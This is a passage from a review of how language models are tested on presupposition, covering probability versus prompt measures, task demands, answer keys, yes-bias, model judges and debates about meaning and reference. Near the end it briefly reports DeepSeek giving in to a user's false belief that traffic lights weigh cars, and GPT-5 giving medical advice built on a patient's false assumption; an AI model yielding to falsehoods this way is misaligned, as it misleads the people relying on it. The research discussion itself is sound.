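The "pragmatically odd" sentences have little to do with pragmatics as the term is usually used in this area. "John was craving a glass of cold tears" is odd because it conflicts with our world knowledge that people don't crave tears. It has no false presupposition or misleading implicature. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models respond to presuppositions.

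However, the formula from Hu and colleagues does clarify how to test presuppositions. When a test compares the probability of "Did he stop smoking last spring?" after two contexts, the string is equally grammatical in both, so the penalty for errors cancels out. The remaining difference is how likely the message is in each context, which is the effect under study. After hearing that Theo never smoked, few people would ask whether he had stopped.

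The message cannot stay constant in such a test, because an unmet presupposition makes the message less likely. But world knowledge also affects how likely it is. String probabilities can therefore separate presupposition from grammar quite easily, but separating it from general plausibility requires a further control, such as the question with "talk about" in place of "stop".

Researchers could check the separation from grammar by adding an error to the question. These log probabilities are invented:

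| Context | "Did he stop smoking last spring?" | "Did he stopped smoking last spring?" |
|---|---|---|
| Theo smoked for ten years. | −20 | −27 |
| Theo has never smoked in his life. | −25 | −32 |

The grammatical error lowers the score by 7 in both contexts, and the unmet presupposition lowers it by 5 in both versions of the question. A model that treats the two problems separately should show this pattern. A reader can easily tell what "Did he stopped smoking" means and takes for granted, so if the unmet presupposition made no difference in the ungrammatical version, the model might be responding to a familiar phrase. The scores −25 and −27 are similar, but one comes from a pragmatic problem and the other from a grammatical one, and the other two scores are needed to show this.

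### The boundary depends on the theory

Even perfect controls would not settle every case, because theorists disagree about what projection is. Jeretič and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether presuppositions are part of the semantic content of expressions, and cite Stalnaker and Heim for opposing views.

The last model in the table of invented scores passes every control but drops presuppositions under "not". On Heim's account, the update rule for "not" makes presuppositions project, so projection follows from the meaning of "not" and the structure of the sentence, without a separate skill of knowing that presuppositions survive. On this account, the model has learned only part of what "not" means, and its failure is one of grammar and word meaning.

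Stalnaker would instead call the same error pragmatic. On his view, the model knows what "not" means but fails to work out what a speaker who says "Theo didn't stop smoking" would normally take for granted. Simons and colleagues, who tie projection to the question under discussion, would see it as a failure to separate the main point from the background.

Pragmatics also plays some role in Heim's account. Her rule allows local accommodation, which gives "Theo didn't stop smoking" a reading in which he may never have smoked, though listeners prefer the reading in which he did. A model that drops the presupposition might have applied the rule correctly and then chosen the less popular reading. If so, it should accept "Theo didn't stop smoking, because he never smoked" and still reject "Theo stopped smoking, but he never smoked".

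Changing the question under discussion would give more direct evidence of how a particular model reaches its answers. If the model computes projection from sentence structure alone, "They didn't know that you can eat raw vegetables" should lead it to infer just as strongly that you can eat raw vegetables whether the question was "What surprised the nutritionist about the children?" or "Which foods are safe to eat raw?" If the inference is weaker with the second question while control scores stay the same, the model must be using more than syntax.

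## How the form of the test changes the result

The same model can pass a test in one form and fail it in another, even when the test has good controls. In the German stories about fruit, GPT-4o filled the gap with the right word only 67% of the time. When Sieker and Zarrieß instead asked it to judge complete sentences, it was right 92% of the time.

### Task demands

A researcher can test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is". The researcher can also quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in three Flan-T5 models from Google and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Prompting nearly always gave worse results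 than reading the probabilities directly. Prompts about grammar worked better when they showed both sentences of a minimal pair together than one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed a term for this from research on children. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the skill under test. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds a task demand, because the child must also understand the story. Hu and Frank measured the effect mostly as a difference in log odds:

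demand gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the accuracy on the less demanding form of the test, and p₂ is the accuracy on the more demanding form. A small model that scores 90% and 60% has a gap of 1.8, while a larger one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.7.

They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap shrank significantly with size for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions about prices. It also shrank as one model, OLMo 7B, was trained further. These models are now old, and for larger models the order can reverse, as it did in some of Pasternak's tests of focus.

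### Do judgements draw on the knowledge that produces text?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods item by item in 21 open models. For each of 1,048 minimal pairs, they computed two preferences:

direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted = log P("1") − log P("2")

The second method prompts the model to say which sentence is better and averages the results over both orders of the sentences. Both methods gave accurate results, and models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when prompted.

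But the two methods often disagreed about which pairs the model got right. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two methods that are each right on 90% of the pairs would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated, but their kappa would be 0.

Song and colleagues then compared each model's judgements with the probabilities of other models, including copies of the same model trained from a different random starting point. If a model used its own probabilities to judge sentences, its judgements should match those probabilities best, but they matched the probabilities of closely related models about equally well. Song and colleagues conclude that the models do not introspect, and that the knowledge behind their judgements differs from the knowledge they use to write.

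A second analysis, which corrected for how similar the two models' probabilities were, also found no special advantage. But that correction makes the test much weaker. If model A's judgements perfectly copied its own probabilities, they would correlate with model B's probabilities exactly as strongly as A's probabilities do. The similarity between the models would then explain everything, and the test would find no advantage. The weak correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities is better evidence. It never exceeded 0.25, although this figure covers only the 294 pairs that divided the models and leaves out the easy ones.

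*Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more positive conclusion after fine-tuning models to predict their own answers. These models predicted their answers better than other models trained on the same facts, but were no better at predicting whether hints would sway them. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so both results could be right.

### Which measure counts as competence?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and the task. Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to strings correspond to its competence, and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejected the distinction for language models in 2023. He argued that extra time doesn't help them, so their behaviour directly reflects their competence. This argument is weaker now because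 many current models reason before answering and change their answers as a result.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts how Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models' accuracy was low, their answers were unstable, and they said "yes" too often. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) turned the same materials into minimal pairs and found that the models' probabilities showed grammatical knowledge that their answers to the prompts had not. Dentella and others objected that this method holds people and models to different standards.

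A wrong answer key can make a result unfair even when models and people take the same test. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined work that had assumed the correct judgements for seven sentences without asking anyone. People disagreed with the assumed answer on six of the seven, and agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five.

Pasternak describes two ways to interpret the findings of Song and colleagues. On the first, a model's judgements show only what it knows about the language, while its probabilities show its command of it. On the second, language models are meant to both interpret and produce text, so both measures are evidence of that command. The second view suits research on presupposition better, because string probabilities test whether a sentence fits its context and prompts test what follows from it. String probabilities also can't be used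 to judge a single sentence on its own, since they partly reflect how likely its message is, as Hu and colleagues argue.

A third measure is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A probe for grammaticality may instead detect how probable a sentence is. To check this, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe for presupposition would need a similar check that it isn't just detecting plausibility.

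### Judging and producing

Sieker and Zarrieß's study, from April 2026, covers three tasks: political questions with false presuppositions, the stories about fruit, and logic puzzles. As "speakers", the models answered the question or filled in a missing word. As "listeners", they judged a finished answer or sentence based on the same item. Fourteen models did the stories and the puzzles, but only GPT-4o, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B did the political questions. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for five of the models:

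| Model | Stories: filled the gap | Stories: judged | Puzzles: filled the gap | Puzzles: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 96 | 48 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 32 | 3 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 92 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 99 | 69 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models judge better than they produce. Some of this advantage comes from guessing. The puzzles had only two possible answers, "true" or "false", so Llama's 51% is about what guessing would give. On the questions about party positions, Mistral rejected only 10% of the falsehoods as a speaker but labelled 38% of the replies correctly as a listener, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The listener's prompt also stated the false presupposition, which the speaker had to find.

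They then asked whether good judgement predicts good production on the same item:

Δ = P(speaker right | listener right) − P(speaker right | listener wrong)

For GPT-4o, Δ was 94 points on the questions about party conferences. This could reflect a close link or, if GPT-4o was judging its own replies, a habit of labelling every reply as a rejection. Those labels would be right whenever the reply rejected the falsehood and wrong whenever it didn't, which would produce a similar Δ.

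In the stories, Δ was negative for most models. GPT-4o, for example, filled the gap correctly in 64% of the items it had judged correctly and in all of those it had misjudged. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a mistake may interfere with avoiding it. A simpler explanation is that most models prefer to write "a". They therefore do well as speakers when "a" is right, but as listeners some of them fail to object to "the" in those same stories. Calculating Δ separately for stories that call for "a" and stories that call for "the" would show whether any negative link remains. The study gives good reason not to infer a model's skill in one role from its score in the other, but it does not show that the two roles require separate knowledge.

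### Three labels or a graded rating

If a model gives "entailment" a probability of 51% and "neutral" 49% for one sentence, and 98% and 2% for another, its label is the same for both. A rating from 0 to 100 could show the difference, but the researcher then has to choose the lowest rating that counts as "entailment", and general knowledge, such as how many people own wetsuits, can influence the rating.

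Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, avoid this by also recording the log odds of two answers:

L = log[P(pragmatic answer) / P(literal answer)]

If "entailment" is the pragmatic answer, L is 0.04 for the first sentence and 3.9 for the second. These probabilities aren't available for many closed models, so a researcher has to estimate them by asking the model the same question many times.

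### "Must be true" or "would you conclude"

Kou and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy" and "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". One prompt asked whether the model would conclude from the first sentence that the speaker believes the second. Another asked whether the second must be true if the first is. With this prompt, GPT-5 and two Claude models chose the pragmatic answer at most 9% of the time.

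That is no sign of incompetence. The sentence would still be literally true if all the teenagers criticised Guy, so "not necessarily" is the right answer to the question asked. The same problem affects presuppositions:

| Question about the second sentence | "Theo smoked some of the cigarettes." / "He didn't smoke them all." | "Theo didn't stop smoking." / "He used to smoke." |
|---|---|---|
| Must it be true? | no | no |
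| Would you conclude that the speaker believes it? | yes | yes |

The "no" in the last column follows from local accommodation, which lets the sentence be true of a man who never smoked. A model that allows for this reading and follows the instruction will answer "neutral". The answer key for a projection test lists "entailment", so the model's answer is scored as wrong even though it interpreted both the sentence and the instruction correctly. Several of the studies of prompted models described above, including *Let's CONFER*, used this strict wording of the instruction.

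Models that reason at length may apply the strict standard even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Kou and colleagues varied how long models could reason before answering. With the "would you conclude" prompt, more reasoning led to more literal readings of "some", "or", or both in 30 of 40 open models and in GPT-5. They also interrupted Qwen3 8B's reasoning about "some" at different points. It gave pragmatic answers 36% of the time at the start, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% by the end. Yet full reasoning raised its accuracy on presuppositions from IMPPRES by 22 points, so the same setting can make a model look worse at one kind of inference and better at another.

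They also varied what the speaker knew, as in the example of Ann and her ten exams. Qwen3 32B barely used this information, with a gap of 4 points between speakers who had checked every case and those who had checked only some. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was 84 points with little reasoning and 63 with a lot. This is fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss-120b does more than link "some" with "not all".

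### Order and yes-bias

Some models favour an option because of its position. In *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025), a study of the Chinese pronoun "ziji", GPT-3.5 leaned towards option A however the prompt was designed. Presenting each item in both orders, as Pasternak did, cancels out a constant preference of this kind.

A preference for "yes" is harder to spot, because "yes" is often the pragmatic answer. Kou and colleagues checked for it by removing the speaker's sentence, and by rewording the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer. The table shows how the answers about "some", "or" and modals changed, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest reasoning settings:

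| What they measured | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pragmatic answers, when "yes" is pragmatic | −15.2 | +19.2 | +10.8 |
| pragmatic answers, when "no" is pragmatic | −3.4 | −13.0 | +5.0 |
| "yes" answers without the speaker's sentence | +26.9 | +7.9 | +3.9 |
| pragmatic answers to "must it be true?" | −8.8 | −9.7 | −1.3 |

Much of the large apparent increase in Sonnet's pragmatic answers with reasoning (first row) is a drift towards answering "yes", as the second and third rows show. GPT-5 also drifted towards "yes" but gave fewer pragmatic answers, so a bias towards "yes" cannot explain its shift to literal readings.

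Including items where the inference fails also helps. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models take a remark about "some places" to mean "some, but not all, places". A second version adds "i think they all do that", which cancels the inference. When Kou and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3 8B, reasoning lowered its accuracy on the first version from 100% to 65% but raised it on the second from 46% to 94%. Average accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but a test with only the first version would have shown a 35-point drop.

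### Worked examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can explain an unfamiliar task, but they can also mislead. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Without reasoning, the model was right 80% of the time with no examples, 72% with five and 68% with thirty. Atwell and colleagues, however, found that examples greatly improved Mixtral's agreement with people on one dataset.

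One possible reason for such differences is that the examples in a prompt also show how often each answer occurs. If the answer to four out of five is "entailment", a model may copy that proportion. A test should therefore use several sets of examples, each with equal numbers of each answer, and report results without examples as well.

### A model as judge

Researchers often use one model to grade another's free answers. Kou and colleagues tried this, but the agreement (kappa) between their judge and labels agreed on by a panel of experts was only 0.33, and the best model reached 0.57. Both fell short of the 0.70 they had required, so they based their main results on multiple-choice answers. Both figures are imprecise because the expert labels covered only 50 answers.

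A model trained to judge doesn't necessarily judge better than other models. M-Prometheus 14B, which its developers built for grading, judged 80% of the sentences about fruit correctly, and 11 of the other 13 models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge of the logic puzzles because it hardly ever answered in the required format.

An unreliable judge also makes the measured differences between models smaller. Suppose one model corrects 80% of false presuppositions and another 60%, and the judge mislabels 22% of answers, whether or not they correct the presupposition. The first model's measured rate is 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 67%, and the second's is 56%, so a 20-point difference shrinks to 11. Human graders need checking too. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* found that 25% of the models' free answers in the earlier work had received a score that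 was too harsh or wrong.

### A test that would withstand these objections

For "Did Theo stop smoking?", such a test would work as follows:

1. **Items.** Pair each target with the controls for parsing, operator and trigger, and with a version in which the context cancels the presupposition.
2. **Question.** Ask "Maria asks, 'Did Theo stop smoking?' Would you conclude that Maria believes he used to smoke?" Ask separately what must be true, and never score one question with the other's answer key.
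3. **Bias.** Present the options in both orders, reword the question so that "no" is the pragmatic answer, and run it once without Maria's sentence.
4. **Settings.** Test each model with the least and the most reasoning it allows, and both with and without balanced examples.
5. **Scoring.** Record the probability of each answer, or estimate it from repeated runs. Count answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers.
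6. **People.** Give the same prompts to people, and compare the spread of their answers with the model's, sentence by sentence.
7. **Production.** Have the model reply to Maria when the context says that Theo never smoked. Use human graders, or a model whose grades match theirs on a large sample of each kind of reply.
8. **Probabilities.** In open models, also run the string probability test, with "talk about smoking" as the control.

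## What the results say about semantic competence

Suppose a model passed all eight parts of that test. Whether it would then understand "Theo didn't stop smoking" depends on what we mean by semantic competence. The term covers at least three abilities:

| Ability | What it involves for "Theo didn't stop smoking" | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| inference | concluding that Theo used to smoke, but not that he has quit | NLI items, ratings |
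| reference | using "Theo" for a particular man and "smoking" for a real activity | none of those described so far |
| common ground | keeping track of whether everyone accepts that Theo smoked, and objecting if it is false | string probabilities in context, questions with false assumptions |

Theo is invented, and a model can label the pair correctly whether or not its word "smoking" has any link to actual smoking. The tests therefore don't show whether a model's words refer to anything in the world, and they cover common ground only in part. People also build common ground during a conversation, for example by asking for clarification, and a test with one question and one answer leaves little room for that. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which models were 77.5% less likely than people to take such steps, and often presumed common ground instead.

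### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions, E, and communicative intents, I, which are what people use the expressions to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression e to an intent i, and understanding means recovering i from e. Intents concern something outside language, such as Theo's habits. The training text contains the expressions but not the intents.

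In their best-known example, a clever octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns to predict one castaway's replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that castaway's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult, it can only send stock praise because it has no idea what coconuts and ropes are. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot help her.

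Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better, so the example is weaker evidence than it was. Their success doesn't refute the argument, because chatbots also learn from human feedback and often from images, and Bender and Koller's claim is about models trained on text alone. They also allow that a model trained on NLI pairs might learn some aspects of meaning, since the labels give information about how sentences relate. The results for BERT and other fine-tuned models therefore neither confirm nor refute their claim. Results for base models, such as those Schuster and Linzen obtained from GPT-2's string probabilities, are more relevant.

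Whether language models grasp meaning depends on how meaning is defined. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the definition that requires reference to things in the world. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They could also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, without ever having seen one, because a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. In this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part of it. A model can learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, just as we can learn about gravity from the moon's movements.

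Presupposition tests are most informative on this view. The role of "stop" includes its links to "used to" and "still", and what happens to those links under "not" and "if". Piantadosi and Hill say something similar about logic, where the symbol AND means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. A model that infers a past habit from every "stop", even in "If Theo used to smoke, he has stopped", has learned only part of the role. Competence in this sense is a matter of degree, just as people meant something by "water" before they knew its chemical composition, and their concept became richer when they found out.

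### Reference through a history of use

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that meaning requires reference but argue that reference is easier to achieve than it seems. Suppose ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

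Luke may know nothing about Peano except that one false sentence. When he uses the name, it still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence has the same link to Peano if it counts as a member of that community. Mandelkern and Linzen find no convincing reason to exclude models, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

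The main objection, made by Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have them. Mandelkern and Linzen answer one version with the example of Luke, who intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem but still refers to Peano. They leave open whether models can have the weaker intention to use a name as the community does, without ever thinking about it, and they warn against demanding more from models than from children.

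On accounts of this kind, a model doesn't need to be good at inference for its words to refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a program that copies long runs of words from its training text produces meaningful words, because the words inherit their meaning from the original text. Such a program might fail every item about Theo, and a perfect score on those items would not show that "Theo" refers to anyone.

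### Five positions and a sixth

Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". They argue that only one of them, the link between a representation and what it refers to, decides whether a model's output has meaning of its own. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions and defends a sixth:

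| Position | Inference | Reference | Defended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | Bender and Koller |
| 2 | yes | no | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | yes | yes, because relations inside the model mirror relations in the world | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | yes | yes, through the history of words | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | yes | only in chatbots, through human feedback | Mollo and Millière |
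| 6 | yes | yes, through both internal structure and history | Søgaard |

Søgaard argues against the first position. Models are too small to memorise their training text, he says, so they have to guess missing words, and guessing well requires knowing, for example, that a car is a vehicle. He suspects that most defenders of the first position would accept the second if pressed.

To extend his argument from inference to reference, Søgaard points out that researchers can match the words of two languages without a dictionary, using representations learned from separate texts. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how pieces of text relate. But Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result as evidence for conceptual roles, and Bender and Koller suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding at all. Matching words with other words doesn't connect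 them to the world. Søgaard's other example, simple mappings between text representations and image representations, is better evidence because images at least come from outside language.

He also objects that the fifth position implies something absurd, namely that two identical copies of a model could differ in whether they understand if only one had been trained with human feedback. Someone who accepts the story of Luke and the ants may not find this absurd, since in that story only one of two identical strings of words refers.

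His objection to relying on history alone is stronger. Suppose two models learn from the same text that "door" completes "Benny slams the ...", but one connects "door" with "slams" and the other connects it with "Benny". Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand more. The models differ in their inferences, and a controlled test could detect this by changing the name.

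Researchers were already divided in 2022, when about half of those surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the terms of the dispute, arguing that a language is the totality of its texts and that the demand for grounding comes from particular theories. If this is right, a model could have full linguistic competence even if its words did not refer to anything.

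### Is presupposition formal or functional?

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) draw a different distinction that is more useful for locating errors. They separate formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language in the world. They base this on the human brain, where a network of regions responds to language but not to arithmetic, logic or reasoning about other minds. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess.

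They count the meanings of words and the way those meanings combine as formal. World knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning are functional. Pragmatics can fall on either side. Applied to presupposition, their categories give roughly this division:

| What the model has to do | Example | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| know what a trigger presupposes | "stop" requires an earlier habit | formal |
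| combine the trigger with "not" or "if" | "Theo didn't stop smoking" | formal |
| keep track of what exists in the story | no dog after "John doesn't own a dog" | functional |
| judge whether the presupposition is plausible | "didn't stop going to the moon" | functional |
| decide whether to accept or correct it | a question about a speech nobody gave | functional |

We can't classify a presupposition error as formal or functional until we know which step failed. Mahowald and colleagues classify "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown" as a failure to keep track of the situation, which is functional. But the error could equally come from not knowing what "the" requires, which would be formal. Zhu and Frank's results favour the first explanation for a related error, since the models they tested did better when the text explicitly stated that two dogs were distinct.

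*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) criticizes the division itself, arguing that even if adults use separate brain mechanisms for language and thought, it doesn't follow that the two develop separately. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the same division inside five models. For each of ten tasks, they identified a circuit, a small part of the model that can still do the task when the rest is disabled. Circuits for formal tasks shared few components with those for functional tasks, but also few with each other, so there was no single "language region". However, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional tasks.

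The same method could show whether presupposition is one skill or several. Researchers could find the circuit that handles "stop" under negation, then check whether it also handles "again" under negation and whether it can reject a false presupposition in a question. If it could handle "again" but not reject the false presupposition, that would support the division in the table.

Many of the clearest failures of recent large models are on the functional side. GPT-5, for instance, often mentioned a patient's false assumption and then gave advice that depended on it. But this is partly because researchers have tested the largest models on many questions with false presuppositions and on very few projection items with full controls.

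### Is "pattern matching" a lack of competence?

In their study of the proviso problem, Azin and colleagues conclude that models rely on "shallow pattern matching rather than semantic or pragmatic reasoning". Similar conclusions are common, and *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) lists some of the usual evidence for them: neural networks have failed to apply what they learned to new combinations of words, models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and minor changes in formatting can drastically change a model's accuracy.

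The term is rarely defined, as *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) complains before offering a formal definition. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that if patterns can be as abstract as we like, nearly everything a model does is pattern matching. What matters is which patterns it uses. When a model reads "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again", it could follow any of these rules:

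1. If the premise contains "again", answer "entailment".
2. If the premise contains "again", infer that the event described with "again" has happened before.
3. Do the same, unless the "if" clause already says that it has happened.

The first rule wrongly implies that Nadia has seen Star Wars. The second avoids this mistake but incorrectly treats "If Nadia has seen Titanic, she'll never watch it again" as implying that she has seen it. The third gets both sentences right and is close to Karttunen's theory of "if" as a filter. All three rules are patterns, but a model that reliably followed the third would have some semantic competence.

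Søgaard adds that unreliable cues aren't always superficial, since a model can learn a misleading association between two meanings. It can also learn a superficial cue that is perfectly reliable, such as a fact about word order. Showing that a model used an unreliable cue therefore doesn't show that it learned only about form.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses BERT's well-known tendency to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from the same words. This shortcut may partly explain why BERT did well on ordinary NLI data, but BERT's failures on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer matter much more for judging whether it understands language. Using a surface cue counts against competence when the cue and the meaning lead to different answers and the model follows the cue. The items that replaced Star Wars with Titanic meet this condition, and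 they are the best evidence that Azin and colleagues have.

#### Attribution scores

The attribution scores, which measure how much each word influenced the answer, add little evidence. Azin and colleagues take both RoBERTa's steady high scores for the trigger words and DeBERTa's steady low ones as signs that the models relied on position. If high and low scores both count as signs of this, the weight on the trigger cannot support the conclusion. RoBERTa also rejected more of the changed possessive items than DeBERTa did, so relying heavily on the trigger phrase may have helped.

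Disabling parts of a model, as Hanna and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence because it shows what the answer depends on. Even then, we shouldn't expect to find a neat mechanism for projection. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that if linguistic competence requires a circuit that implements a rule exactly, neither brains nor large neural networks have linguistic competence.

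#### Stated reasoning

In the later study of likelihood ratings, Azin and colleagues used the models' explanations instead, and took Qwen's low checklist score as a sign that it may match people through surface patterns. They also mention evidence that models' explanations sometimes justify an answer after the fact. When that happens, the quality of the explanation doesn't show how good the inference was.

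The same is true of people. Most English speakers conclude from "Theo didn't stop smoking" that he used to smoke, but few could explain why in terms that would satisfy a semanticist. Azin and colleagues report no checklist scores for people, so we don't know whether people's explanations would score better than Qwen's.

A more direct method would be to edit the model's reasoning. If a model writes "'his wetsuit' means that Jack has one", a researcher could change this to "'his wetsuit' leaves open whether Jack has one" and let the model continue. If the model's rating stays the same, the rating probably wasn't based on that step.

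#### Do people use the same shortcuts?

Concluding that a model lacks competence because it uses surface cues also assumes that competent people don't use them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. In one item, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often got this wrong. They did better at saying where a city is after someone turns around than at saying where a painting is, although turning around changes neither answer.

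People were right 71% of the time. A second group often repeated its mistakes when it saw the same items again, which suggests that the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. Gemma 4 12B was right only 61% of the time, but it had trouble with largely the same kinds of item as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, and their answers resembled people's less.

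Studdiford and Lupyan then disturbed individual neurons in the models. Neurons that responded to specific content contributed more to the models' resemblance to people than neurons that responded to abstract structure. They can't do this experiment on people, so the claim that people reason by matching patterns remains an inference from similar behaviour. None of the items tests presupposition, but the study shows that sensitivity to irrelevant content is compatible with ordinary human understanding.

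How much an error tells us therefore depends on how often competent speakers make it. A simple measure is

strength of evidence = P(error | not competent) / P(error | competent)

Across all the items in Studdiford and Lupyan's study, people were wrong 29% of the time. Someone guessing between the two answers would be wrong 50% of the time, only about 1.7 times as often. If people made a particular error 2% of the time, a guesser would be 25 times as likely as a person to make it. People probably also rarely make the error of concluding that Nadia has seen Star Wars, but Azin and colleagues didn't ask a group of people about it.

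#### Small models and large ones

Much of the evidence for the "pattern matching" verdict on presupposition comes from small or old models. A small model that fails may simply be too small. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right German article or quantifier less than half the time, while GPT-5 made no mistakes. But if a small model trained only on text can handle a presupposition, then text contains enough information to learn it, and a larger model can probably learn it too.

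But larger models may not be better in every sense. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 gained accuracy on Studdiford and Lupyan's items without becoming more like people. If competence means matching human judgements, including where people are unsure, a more capable model could score lower.

### What would count for and against competence

A model that has learned a rule about presupposition should be able to apply it to a new trigger. Researchers could teach a model two invented verbs, "fendle" and "morp", using only short exchanges like these:

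| Statement | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ana fendled dancing. | No, she still dances. |
| Ana morped dancing. | No, she never danced. |

"Ana fendled dancing" and "Ana morped dancing" both mean that Ana used to dance and no longer does. The verbs differ in which part is the main point, the part a plain "no" normally denies. "Fendle" works like "stop" and presupposes that she used to dance. "Morp" presupposes that she doesn't dance now. "Did Ana fendle dancing?" should therefore suggest that she used to dance, and "Did Ana morp dancing?" that she doesn't dance now. A model that had only learned to treat both verbs as "stop" would conclude from either question that she used to dance. People would have to take the test too, since they might find a verb like "morp" hard to learn.

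Correct filtering would be good evidence of semantic competence if models were scored on pairs of sentences and got credit only for answering both correctly. For example, "If Theo has a wife, his wife hates sonnets" does not imply that he has a wife, but "If Theo has a dog, his wife walks it" normally does. A model that always accepts the presupposition, or never does, would then score zero instead of 50%.

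A model's agreement with people is better evidence of semantic competence when it covers how certain people are as well as which labels they choose. The agreement should remain after researchers subtract what general knowledge predicts, such as how many people own wetsuits. The right standard is how well one group of people predicts another. If two groups' answers correlate at 0.6, a model whose answers correlate with theirs at 0.55 is doing about as well as anyone could expect.

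The strongest evidence against a model's semantic competence would be that it passes the controls for parsing, operators and triggers but still accepts a presupposition about the wrong film or the wrong person. Answers that change with details that don't affect people's answers, as GPT-3's did when "a man" replaced "someone", would also count against it. Such errors are stronger evidence if they persist across different wordings of the question and when the model reasons for longer.

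Some failures count against only one kind of competence. When DeepSeek finally gave in to the user who thought that traffic lights weigh cars, it failed to keep a falsehood out of the common ground, even though it had identified the presupposition correctly from the beginning.
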